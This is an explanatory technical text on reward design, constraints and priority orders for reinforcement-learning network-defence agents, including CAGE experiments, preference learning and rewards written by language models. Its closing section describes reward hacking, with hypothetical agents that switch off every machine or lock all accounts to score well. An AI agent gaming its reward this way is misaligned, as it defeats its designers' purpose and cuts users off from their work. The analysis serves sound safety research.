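A service-level agreement is a contract in which a provider promises a measurable level of service, such as 99.9% uptime. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that allows 43.2 minutes of outage.

Two other limits come from disaster planning. NIST's guidance on contingency planning defines the recovery time objective as the longest time a system can stay unavailable before the effect on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the point in time before an outage to which the organisation must be able to recover its data. If the recovery point objective is four hours, people may lose at most four hours of work, so restoring the file server at four in the afternoon from a midnight backup would exceed the limit by losing sixteen hours of work.

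The service-level agreement caps the monthly total, while the two objectives apply to each outage and each restore. None of them covers theft, so an organisation has to set its own limit on theft or leave it as the loss the agent minimises.

A training episode usually represents an attack, and most of the month has none, so the episode's budget should be based on the number of incidents expected that month. If the company expects four, each can use 10.8 minutes of the 43.2-minute monthly allowance, or less if planned maintenance uses part of it. Spreading the allowance evenly over the month would give an episode of 100 one-minute steps a budget of six seconds, so the agent could never take anything offline.

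A contractual uptime limit isn't always absolute, because many agreements give the customer a partial refund when the provider misses the target. A company that let an intruder copy its customer database to avoid paying that refund would lose more than it saved.

### How an agent learns to stay within a limit

The constrained Markov decision process adds costs and limits to the usual learning problem. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, uses it for network defence. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

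$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_k}(\pi) \le B_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_{c_k}$ is the expected total of cost $k$, such as minutes of outage, and $B_k$ is the limit on that cost.

The usual solution gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$, which is a penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The agent first improves its policy for the current penalties, by maximising

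$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{c_k}(\pi) - B_k\big)$$

The algorithm then compares the average cost $\hat{J}_{c_k}$ with the limit and adjusts the penalty:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_{c_k} - B_k)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it has budget left. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

The file-server policies from the earlier example show how it works. In a year, policy A (isolate at every alert) has 10 stolen files and 90 hours of outage, B (wait for several alerts) has 60 of each, and C (never isolate) has 90 files and 10 hours. Suppose the limit is 60 hours and $\eta$ is 0.01. In each round, the agent picks the policy with the lowest total of stolen files plus $\lambda$ times hours of outage:

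| Round | Multiplier | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice | Outage | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 | A | 90 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 37 | 78 | 93 | A | 90 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 64 | 96 | 96 | A | 90 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 91 | 114 | 99 | A | 90 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 118 | 132 | 102 | C | 10 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 73 | 102 | 97 | A | 90 | 1.0 |

From then on the multiplier moves up and down around 1, where A and C tie and an hour of outage counts as much as one stolen file. The multiplier is therefore a weight, but training sets it based on the limit and the available policies. A manager can still inspect it, and would probably want a looser limit if each extra hour of uptime meant 500 more stolen files.

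In the long run, the agent chooses A in five rounds out of eight and C in the other three. This averages exactly 60 hours of outage and 40 stolen files, compared with 60 stolen files for B. The best policy under the limit is therefore random, with the agent following A with a probability of 62.5% each January and C otherwise. Randomising helps when a mixture of policies gets a better result within the limit than any single policy can. Because the best policy here is a mixture, the designer can't just keep the policy the agent has when training stops. After round 6 that would be A, which breaks the limit by 30 hours.

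The company would still have 90 hours of outage in five years out of eight, because the constraint applies only to the expected total. If the limit has to hold every year, and each policy gives the same results every year, B is the better choice. A designer needs to know whether the organisation's limit applies to the expected total or to every period. A monthly target in a contract usually has to be met every month.

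### A minimum availability for a replicated service

Hammar and Stadler apply this approach to their replicated web service. Besides the controllers that decide when to recover each machine, a central controller decides when to add another machine. It minimises the average number of machines while keeping availability above a stated minimum. The service counts as available while no more than a fixed number of machines have crashed or are under the attacker's control.

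Their model gives the probability of each change in the number of healthy machines, so they don't need to adjust a multiplier by trial and error. They solve a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of time the system spends taking each action in each situation. This took less than two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 machines. They prove that, under some assumptions, the best policy is a random mixture of two simple rules. Each rule adds a machine when the number of healthy ones falls to a certain level, which can differ between the rules. This is the same kind of mixture as that of A and C.

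They tested the whole design on 13 physical servers against ten types of intrusion, in steps of one minute. These are the averages for a service that starts with three copies:

| Recovery method | Availability | Steps before recovery starts | Share of time with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and Stadler's controllers | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Every 15 steps | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Every 25 steps | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
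| No recovery | 8% | – | 0% |

The controllers responded much faster than the fixed schedules but needed more recoveries. However, 99% availability allows 7.2 hours of outage in 30 days, ten times as much as a 99.9% agreement, and the margin of error is a full percentage point. The test therefore can't show whether the system would meet the stricter target. The file server is also a harder case than a replicated service, where users can turn to the other copies while one recovers.

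Hammar (2025) claims in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that these strategies can ensure any chosen level of availability and time to recovery. This seems too strong for a real network, because the proof assumes that some policy can reach the chosen level and the model treats break-ins on different machines as independent. An intruder with one stolen administrator password might take over several copies at once. Hammar and Stadler justify the independence assumption by running the copies on different software in different places, which helps against a shared software flaw but not against a shared password.

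In CyberBattleSim, an open-source gym from Microsoft, the designer can set a minimum service level for the defender. If availability falls below it, the episode ends and the attacker wins. The learning agent is normally the attacker, so it can earn the reward for winning by getting the defender to take too many machines offline.

### A budget for restores in CAGE 4

Silva, of the Brazilian company Oxaala Tecnologias and the Federal University of Bahia, tested limits in the CAGE 4 simulator. The five defending agents share three budgets for each 500-step episode: 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert, and 20 firewall changes. The constrained agents learn with multipliers, and once a budget is used up, the software blocks any action that would draw on it.

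| Defenders | Average score | Restores per episode | Episodes with more than 50 restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Simple rules that react to alerts | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| Learning without limits | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Learning with limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Learning with limits and further safeguards | −8,144 | 48 | 13.8% |

With the limits in place, restores fell by 96% from the third row to the fourth, and longer training runs gave much the same result. The constrained agents also stayed within the restore budget in all 120 test episodes on networks with unfamiliar layouts.

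However, they defended worse than agents that did nothing. Silva attributes the lower score to staying within the budgets and argues that an agent that breaks them is unfit for use whatever its score. But doing nothing also stays within every budget and scores −6,792, so the best policy under these limits must score at least that much. At least part of the shortfall therefore comes from poor training, and it doesn't show how much the limits themselves lower the score. The constrained agents in the fourth row also left more than two thirds of their restores unused.

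None of the agents in this comparison seems to have learned to defend well. Silva gives −113 as the published score of the best hand-written entry in the CAGE 4 competition and −193 for the best team of learning agents. Those entries ran under a different setup, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the ones here, but the gap is very large. To find out how much limits reduce security, someone would have to add them to a strong defender.

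The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the multipliers from that of the block. If the block stops restores at about 50, the average can hardly exceed the budget, so the multiplier for restores is unlikely to rise much. Silva leaves testing each mechanism separately to later work.

The budget counts restores, so restoring an idle machine uses as much of it as restoring a busy one, as with CAGE 2's fixed penalty. Outages caused by the attacker don't count toward the budget.

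### Limits on the worst cases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on an expected amount, on a probability and on what may happen in any single state. An agent can meet a limit on expected downtime and still break a service-level agreement. Suppose it causes 2 minutes of outage in 95% of incidents and 100 minutes in the other 5%. The average is 6.9 minutes, well within the budget of 10.8 minutes per incident. But a single long outage uses more than twice the monthly allowance, and with four incidents a month, there is a 19% chance of at least one in any given month. Every long outage would also exceed a recovery time objective of one hour.

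A designer can instead limit the probability of a long outage, for example to 1%, or limit the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, which Bates and colleagues use to test their agents. In the example, the worst 5% of incidents average 100 minutes, so a 60-minute limit on that average would rule this agent out. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier methods that can train an agent under such limits.

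These limits are harder to learn because the agent sees few bad episodes. Silva tried a related method that trains only on the lowest-scoring tenth of episodes. With batches of eight, which Silva uses for the most elaborate agents, the agent learns from only one episode per batch. Agents trained this way averaged −6,509 in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with −6,226 for agents trained with a similar method on all episodes. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because they had trained for half as long. They made about 430 restores per episode, since nothing in the method limited outages.

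### Priority orders

A designer who can't name a limit may still know which goal comes first. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the first objective and uses the second only to choose among the policies that remain, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. If $\Pi_0$ is the set of all policies, each objective $i$ narrows the set further:

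$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \Big\}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon_i$ is zero for a strict order.

A strict priority order can make the agent accept a large loss on a lower-priority goal for a small gain on a higher-priority one. Suppose the file server had a fifth policy, E, with 11 stolen files and 20 hours of outage. If preventing theft comes first, the agent has to choose A, with 10 stolen files and 90 hours of outage, even though E would avoid 70 of those hours with only one more stolen file. A tolerance of one file would let it choose E.

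The problem is worse when the agent can isolate the server permanently. No intruder can steal files over the network from an isolated server, but any server in use carries some risk, so an agent that puts preventing theft first would never reconnect it. If uptime came first, the agent would isolate the server only when it expected the intruder to cause an even longer outage. Strict priority orders seem more useful for goals that many policies can meet completely, such as never deleting the only copy of a database, because the agent can then choose among those policies to pursue its other goals.

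Skalse and colleagues present two ways to train such an agent. In one, the agent estimates the value of each action separately for every objective. It discards actions that are more than a small tolerance $\tau$ below the best on the first objective, then compares the rest on the second. The losses on the first objective can add up over an episode and approach $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1 per decision, the agent can lose nearly 10 points, which is about the penalty for one disruption of the operational server in CAGE 2.

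The other way uses Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm first measures how well the agent can do on the first objective, then requires it to stay within a tolerance of that level while it learns the second. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how much theft is avoidable, but can't control how much outage the agent will accept to avoid theft.

O'Driscoll and colleagues describe priority orders as close to learning under constraints, but they did not test one in their cyber gym. Most of the evidence for priority orders in network defence therefore comes from other fields.

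### Forbidden actions and human approval

Designers can also put a limit outside the reward. An action mask removes forbidden options before the agent chooses, while a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is forbidden. Either can enforce the recovery point objective. If the last backup is more than four hours old, the software blocks any restore of the file server until someone has saved a newer copy of the documents. The agent doesn't have to learn the rule, so the rule holds from the first step, as long as the backup record is correct.

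Hammar and Stadler use a rule like this to keep the controllers from recovering too many machines at once. The software that carries out the recoveries enforces the rule, which is not part of the problem that each controller solves.

Hicks and colleagues warn that operational constraints can be difficult to represent in the agent's set of actions. For example, forbidding the agent to isolate the payroll server doesn't protect payroll if the agent can still block all traffic to that part of the network. The rule has to forbid the effect, which here is cutting off payroll, so the software needs to predict what each action will do.

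Silva tested a shield that uses a model trained on recorded episodes to estimate the chance that the defenders will exceed a budget within the next 100 steps. If the estimate for restores is above 5%, the shield chooses another action. In 100 episodes, the shield reduced violations of the restore budget from 13.8% to 5% and improved the average score from −8,144 to −7,331. However, the defenders exceeded the firewall budget in 31% of episodes. This was a single run, so the exact figures could easily change.

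A rule might require a person to approve the isolation of any critical machine. Approval is sensible where a wrong decision would stop a hospital ward or a factory, but waiting for it gives the intruder more time, as in the response simulation described earlier. In the meantime, the agent could take a milder step, such as slowing large transfers out of the machine, which would let most users keep working.

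Silva's experiments provide little evidence about human approval. In one version, the agent is meant to ask a person when it is unsure, but Silva set the confidence threshold to zero, so low confidence never triggered this gate. When the gate is triggered in the simulator, the agent does nothing.

### When the limit fails

A multiplier starts to rise only after the agent breaks the limit. In the file-server example, the agent causes 90 hours of outage in each of the first four rounds. This is harmless in a gym, but an agent that learns on a live network would need hard rules as well. Skalse and colleagues also say that their methods don't guarantee safety during learning. Even after training, the agent has learned to meet the limit only under the conditions it trained in. If the real network produces twice as many alerts, the agent may cause twice as much outage, unless something else stops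 it.

A heavy attack can also make the limit impossible to meet. Suppose the attacker causes at least 90 hours of outage whatever the agent does, and the limit is still 60. The multiplier rises by at least 0.3 in every round. After 1,000 rounds it reaches at least 300, and the agent would give up 300 files to avoid one hour of outage. Protecting data has almost no influence on the agent's choices by then, yet the outage still exceeds the limit. Capping the multiplier would prevent this.

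Silva avoids setting limits that no policy can meet by counting only the defenders' own actions, since defenders can always stay within the limits by doing nothing. The limits then give the agent no reason to prevent outages that the attacker causes, so the ordinary reward has to account for them. Hammar and Stadler suggest choosing an availability target that some policy can meet. That works during planning, but a company can't renegotiate its service-level agreement during an attack.

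The most worrying weakness is that an attacker can deliberately use up the budget. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that a flood of false alerts could make their controllers perform too many recoveries. They propose to study this as a game against an attacker who knows how the controllers respond, and Hammar's thesis recasts the problem as a game.

A hard block makes the attack more rewarding. Under Silva's budgets, an attacker who provokes 50 restores in the first 100 steps leaves the defenders unable to restore anything for the remaining 400. The separate budget for unjustified restores offers little protection, because a restore counts as justified if the agent can see even one alert anywhere in its part of the network. A forged alert would meet that condition, and CAGE 4's ordinary false alarms might too.

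Silva tested the defenders against an attacker that learned from experience. The unconstrained defenders lost up to 1,147 points relative to their initial score, and the constrained ones lost up to 476. But Silva tested only one trained set of defenders for each method, and the constrained ones had fewer points to lose because they already scored so poorly. Silva also didn't measure whether the attacker had learned to waste the defenders' restores.

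Some precautions would make this attack harder. When the budget runs low, the agent could ask a person before each restore instead of losing the option, and the person could decide that stopping a theft justifies breaking a service-level agreement. The company could also reserve part of the budget for its most important servers, so that false alerts on staff computers can't use it up.

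## Rewards drawn from human judgement and from language models

Someone has to write down weights, limits and priority orders before training starts. Most security analysts would find that hard, but they can usually pick the better of two responses to the same incident. Their judgement seems worth using, since five people did better than every automated agent in the cyber-range trial by Nyberg and colleagues. Researchers can learn a reward from people's choices or actions, and some now ask a language model to write one.

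### Learning a reward from comparisons

In preference learning, people compare pairs of examples, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Chatbot developers rely on this method because they cannot write a precise function for what people want from an answer, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For an agent that acts step by step, people compare short recordings of its behaviour.

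The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies to flying. If $R(A)$ is the total reward for response $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other, and an option whose reward is one point higher has a 73% probability. The algorithm searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

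Suppose 100 analysts compare responses to a break-in on the file server. All figures are invented.

| Response | Hours of outage | Files stolen | Analysts who prefer it to leaving the server up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the server up | 0 | 15 | – |
| Short isolation | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Long isolation | 6 | 5 | 30 |

Let the reward be minus $w_f$ per stolen file and minus $w_h$ per hour of outage. Under the model, 80% support means a lead of $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$ points and 30% support means a lead of $\ln(30/70) = -0.85$. This gives two equations:

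$$10w_f - 2w_h = 1.39 \qquad\qquad 10w_f - 6w_h = -0.85$$

The solution is $w_h = 0.56$ and $w_f = 0.25$, so an hour of outage counts as much as 2.2 stolen files. An agent trained on this reward would accept up to 4.5 hours of outage to save ten files, a figure that no analyst had to state.

Nobody seems to have published a network-defence agent trained on analysts' comparisons of whole responses. The nearest application is *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025), in which a reinforcement-learning agent decides which alerts to pass to an analyst and adjusts to the analyst's feedback so that similar alerts don't keep coming back to people. This saves staff time, but the agent doesn't have to decide whether to take a server offline.

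### Which analysts, and which incidents

The 4.5 hours depend on who was asked. Suppose half of the 100 analysts work in security and half in operations, and they chose as follows:

| Group | Prefer short isolation | Prefer long isolation | Outage worth accepting to save ten files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 security staff | 48 | 27 | 6.2 hours |
| 50 operations staff | 32 | 3 | 2.7 hours |
| All 100 | 80 | 30 | 4.5 hours |

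If 80 of the 100 had come from security, with the same opinions within each group, the pooled figure would have been 5.6 hours. The choice of panel therefore partly determines the weights. Fitting a separate reward for each group would at least show the disagreement to the manager who has to settle it.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of breach costs, one breach in 100 was vastly more expensive than the rest. A panel that judges 50 such breaches has a 60% chance of never seeing an expensive one. If the panel does see one, the analyst's choice to prevent it counts as a single preference, the same as a choice to save ten files. A designer can add invented disasters to the comparisons, but few analysts have lived through a real one, and the designer has to decide how bad the invented ones should be.

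Analysts can also judge only what a recording contains. If an intruder copies files without raising an alert, a response that missed the theft may look better than one that interrupted forty people. A simulator can reveal the theft afterwards if its designer included files to steal. The aircraft study describes the choice of features (the quantities that the learned reward may depend on) as crucial. A neural network can learn its own features, but it is then hard for people to check what the reward depends on.

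Comparisons also take up experts' time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that experts gave 86.7% more preferences when they compared groups of behaviours instead of pairs. This would make it easier to use a larger panel, but wouldn't resolve disagreements among its members.

### Inferring a reward from what defenders did

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The method normally assumes that the expert was trying to maximise some reward and did so reasonably well. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a common form for the unknown reward:

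$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Each $\phi$ describes something about the situation $s$ or the action $a$, such as whether the expert isolated a server while people were using it. The algorithm estimates the weights. The Bayesian version combines a prior belief about which rewards are plausible with how well each candidate reward explains the recorded actions.

For instance, suppose that in the logs an analyst isolates the order system only when the probability of a breach is above about 12%. If the analyst was weighing the two losses, a breach must count about eight times as much as the outage. But perhaps isolation needed a manager's signature, and the analyst didn't want to wake the manager when the probability was lower. The algorithm would then wrongly attribute this reluctance to a high value on uptime, and an agent trained on the result would be just as slow to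 isolate the system, even if it didn't need a signature.

Experts may also fall short of their own goals. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref and Wei (2026) had people defend cloud assets against a learning attacker. Some participants also received probabilities for the attacker's next moves, but this did not lead them to protect more data overall by a statistically reliable margin. A reward inferred from their play could encode reasoning errors as preferences.

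Most applications of inverse reinforcement learning to network security infer what the attacker wants, which can help a defender predict the next target. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a defender chooses which exploits to block while learning about the attacker's intent. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) also treats the attacker as the expert and the defender as the learner, using a network of eight nodes. In both studies, however, the penalty for each defensive action is set in advance, so the designer must still decide how heavily to penalise interruptions to users.

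*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) proposed inferring rewards from cyber experts' recorded behaviour and suggested that the method could also learn from live defence data. This is closer to what a designer of defending agents needs, but it was only a proposal. No published defending agent seems to derive its trade-off between data loss and uptime from records of expert defenders.

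### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can propose a reward in seconds, without a panel or years of logs. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a paper for an AAAI 2026 workshop. They used Cyberwheel, a training environment that simulates a network, here with 15 machines. The defending agent could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The attacking agent followed a script that ran from scanning the network to "impact", such as encrypting a machine or stealing data.

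The researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the simulator and a file of baseline rewards based on experts' advice. They told it to answer as an expert in cyber operations and asked how to make the defender more "proactive". In the first answer, the defender earned 20 points for every decoy. The researchers then asked for a version in which decoys still had some cost:

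| Defender's action | Expert baseline | Proactive, version 1 | Proactive, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, and −1 per step | −5, and −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, and +2 per step | −5, and −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, and −2 per step | −10 |

They also asked for an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker. The defender loses points when the attacker succeeds against a real machine and gains them when the attacker falls for a decoy, so these personas change the defender's reward too. An impact is worth 50 in the baseline, 150 plus 50 per step in the aggressive version, and 15 plus 50 per step in the stealthy version.

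Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and ran 50 test episodes of 100 steps. They measured how long the attacker needed for its first impact. These are the numbers of steps that it needed in at least 95% of episodes, so higher is better:

| Defender's reward | Baseline attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
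| Proactive, version 1 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, version 2 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

They conclude that a defender should use the baseline policy against a baseline attacker and switch to version 2 against a stealthy or aggressive one. This doesn't follow, because the attacker ran the same script every time and, as they acknowledge, the persona changes only the points. The experiment therefore compares nine reward functions against a single attacker. Experts supplied all the numbers for only one of the nine, which scored 15. Of the eight that include numbers from the language model, one did better, with 18, one did equally well and six did worse. With 50 episodes, each score depends on the two or three worst episodes, so the difference between 18 and 15 could be luck.

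Some of the proposed numbers are hard to defend. In the published formula, a per-step amount applies at every remaining step of the episode. At the start of a 100-step episode under version 2, the defender therefore loses about 105 points in total for doing nothing, 55 for placing a decoy and 10 for removing one. Before counting the attacker's actions, removing decoys carries the smallest penalty, even though this defender is described as proactive. The simulator may handle the per-step amounts differently, which a designer would have to check before using the numbers.

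None of the defender's three actions interrupts users, and an impact has the same value whether the attacker steals data or encrypts a machine. The study therefore provides no evidence that a language model can weigh data loss against uptime. If a model proposed ten points for an hour of outage, the company would still need to justify that number. Weights borrowed from earlier research need the same justification. Mujtaba and colleagues took the weights in their damage score from a previous study and explained that tuning them was not their aim.

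### Advice instead of weights

A safer way to use a language model is to keep the main reward unchanged and use the model's advice to add small bonuses. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) did this for CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 in *Ask the Expert*. From time to time during training, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite examples of spreading intrusions, and it recommended an action for each affected machine. The agent earned a bonus of up to 0.01 points for choosing a recommended or related action. The finished agent runs without the language model.

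After 300,000 training steps, the average scores per 100-step episode were:

| Gym and attacker | With advice | No added reward | Best potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, exploring | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, exploring | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The advice helped most early on. After 100,000 steps against the direct attacker in CAGE 2, the scores were −61.3 with advice and −89.7 without it. The potential-based version, which used a threat score calculated from what the defender could see, ended up worse than no shaping in three of the four settings.

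It is less clear that the language model's knowledge caused the difference. The agent earned the full bonus for restoring a machine to which an intrusion had spread if the model's latest answer had left that machine out. It also earned half the bonus for restoring a machine when the model had recommended something else. A fixed bonus for restoring newly compromised machines might have worked just as well, but the study has no such comparison. Either way, the penalties of CAGE 2 still set the trade-off between intrusions and outages.

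### Goals written as instructions

A language model can also be the defender, and its operators can then describe the goal in words, without any reward. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tried this in CAGE 4. The prompt told the model it was a cybersecurity expert defending a network and described each action, but left out the scoring rules and did not mention a game.

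Teams of five agents based on GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 points, compared with −493 for teams trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini is from 2024, so the gap may be out of date. The score measures interrupted service but not stolen data. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language-model team scored worse than no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues object that the score did not reflect how much control the attacker had gained. That is fair, but users in the simulation did lose more service.

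The wording of the prompt took the place of the weights. The language-model agents avoided restoring machines, and Castro and colleagues suspect that this was because the prompt described how a restore disrupts users. A designer who writes "may disrupt users" cannot know beforehand whether the model will treat this as a penalty of 1 or 100. Small changes to the prompt also had inconsistent effects. In a test with a single language-model agent, a prompt with an expert role scored lower than plain instructions with GPT-4o-mini (−3,810 against −2,888) but higher with o1-mini (−3,022 against −3,891). Each experiment had only two episodes, so some of this may be chance.

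### Recovery time as the goal

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, give a language model a more measurable goal, to recover from an attack as fast as possible. Recovery is complete when the defender has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) also counts the steps the defender takes to meet a similar list of conditions. Unlike the CAGE rewards, this goal gives the defender a reason to save evidence before wiping a disk.

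Gao and colleagues trained a fairly small model to imitate 50,000 worked examples, without using a reward. Before each action, the model simulates several possible recoveries and picks the action with the shortest expected recovery. The test score adds 1 for each action, 1 more if the action is superfluous and 20 if the plan fails. On recorded incidents, the model recovered up to 23% faster than larger general-purpose models.

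This score has no term for data loss and includes uptime only through the last condition. Two plans with the same number of useful actions score the same even if one contains the attack in its first action and the other in its fifth, although the intruder could keep copying files in the meantime. The prompt does include instructions to contain the attack first and keep unnecessary disruptions few, but again without specifying how much either matters. The score also leaves out planning time, which averaged 20 minutes for a five-action plan.

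Another language model, GPT-5.2, labelled actions as superfluous, using the recorded responses as a guide. It based these labels on descriptions of the actions, not on their effects on a running network. A defender trained on such labels could learn to write plans that look professional, whether or not they would work.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers can avoid this by rewarding a language model only for results that a program can verify. *Minerva* (2026) does so for questions about cyber threats. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program compares them with the known answer. An exact match earns the full reward, and some questions allow partial credit, such as for naming the right attack technique but the wrong variant. Training then favours the answers that scored above the average for that question. The reward needs no weights for data loss or uptime,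 because diagnosing a threat doesn't disrupt any systems.

They become necessary as soon as the agent acts on the diagnosis. In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent decides whether to contain suspicious traffic, and labelled data show whether each decision was right. Let $a$ be the reward for containing a real attack, $b$ the penalty for a false alarm, $c$ the reward for leaving harmless traffic alone and $d$ the penalty for missing an attack. The agent should contain when the probability of an attack is above

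$$\frac{b+c}{a+b+c+d}$$

If all four values are 1, the threshold is 50%. Raising $b$ to 5 and $c$ to 2 moves it to 78%, with the same data and correct answers. The study tests several profiles, including one that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed attacks, but a company cannot tell from the labels which profile suits it.

They also leave out how much harm a missed attack or a correct containment causes. A missed attack carries the same penalty whether the intruder steals one file or the whole customer database, and containing a real attack earns the full reward even if it locks forty people out of their documents for the afternoon.

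## How agents exploit what the reward leaves out

An agent that locks forty people out of their documents and still earns the full reward is reward hacking, which means it scores well on the reward as written while defeating the purpose its designer intended. In an extreme hypothetical example from the report by CSET and the Turing Institute, an agent keeps malware off every system by switching them all off.

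### The agent that switches everything off

In this invented example, a company has ten machines, and the agent loses 1 point per step for each infected machine. The designer may also deduct $u$ points per step for each offline machine.

| Policy | Infected | Offline | $u=0$ | $u=0.05$ | $u=1$ | $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Clean machines after alerts | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
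| Switch everything off | 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −10 | −50 |

Without an uptime term, the shutdown gets a perfect score, and it remains the best policy when the uptime weight $u$ is below about 0.06. Cleaning is best when $u$ is between about 0.06 and 3.5. Above 3.5, the best policy is to leave the malware alone, because taking one machine offline is penalized more than the 3.5 infections it prevents.

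The range of safe weights depends on how well the agent can defend. If poor alerts cause cleaning to leave 2 machines infected and 3 offline, the range shrinks to between 0.29 and 0.67. If cleaning leaves 3 infected and 4 offline, no weight is safe. The policy that earns the most reward is then to switch everything off when $u$ is below 0.4 and to do nothing when it is above. A designer whose agent keeps shutting down the network may need better detection instead of a different weight.

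The uptime term must also measure what users need. If a machine counts as "up" whenever it has power, an agent could keep all ten running while blocking every user from logging in. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, describes a similar hypothetical case in which a defence policy locks all accounts because of a misaligned reward.

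The designers of CAGE 2 closed one such loophole in advance by making the attacker's first foothold permanent. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this was done "to prevent trivial defence strategies". Without this rule, the defender could presumably evict the attacker in the first step, lose 1 point for the restore and face no further attack.

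### Why an omitted goal tends to suffer

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when omitting something from a reward does the most damage. In their model, people want more of each of several quantities, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every quantity. The agent keeps increasing a reward that counts only some of these quantities. If this process converges, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum.

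Suppose an agent divides 100 minutes between cleaning machines, keeping services running and copying disks as evidence. If the reward has no term for evidence, the agent could earn more reward by spending each minute of disk copying on the other two tasks, so it copies no disks and divides all 100 minutes between those tasks.

The result holds only if the quantities compete for shared resources, the agent can move those resources freely, and it keeps optimising until no improvement remains. Network defence meets these conditions only in part. Evicting an intruder from a crashing server can improve both security and uptime, so an agent that counts only security may help users at first. The two goals conflict once such easy improvements run out. The harm then depends on how low the omitted quantities can fall. Investigating without disk copies is difficult, while a company with no uptime cannot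 work at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can get better results by revising the reward as the agent works.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A stated reward is hackable with respect to the true one if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{stated}}(\pi') > J_{\text{stated}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

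In the ten-machine example, suppose the stated reward has $u=0$ and the true reward has $u=1$. Moving from cleaning to shutdown raises the stated reward from −0.5 to 0 but lowers the true reward from −1.5 to −10, so the stated reward is hackable. If the agent cannot switch machines off, only the other two policies remain. Both rewards prefer cleaning to the other policy, so the stated reward is no longer hackable.

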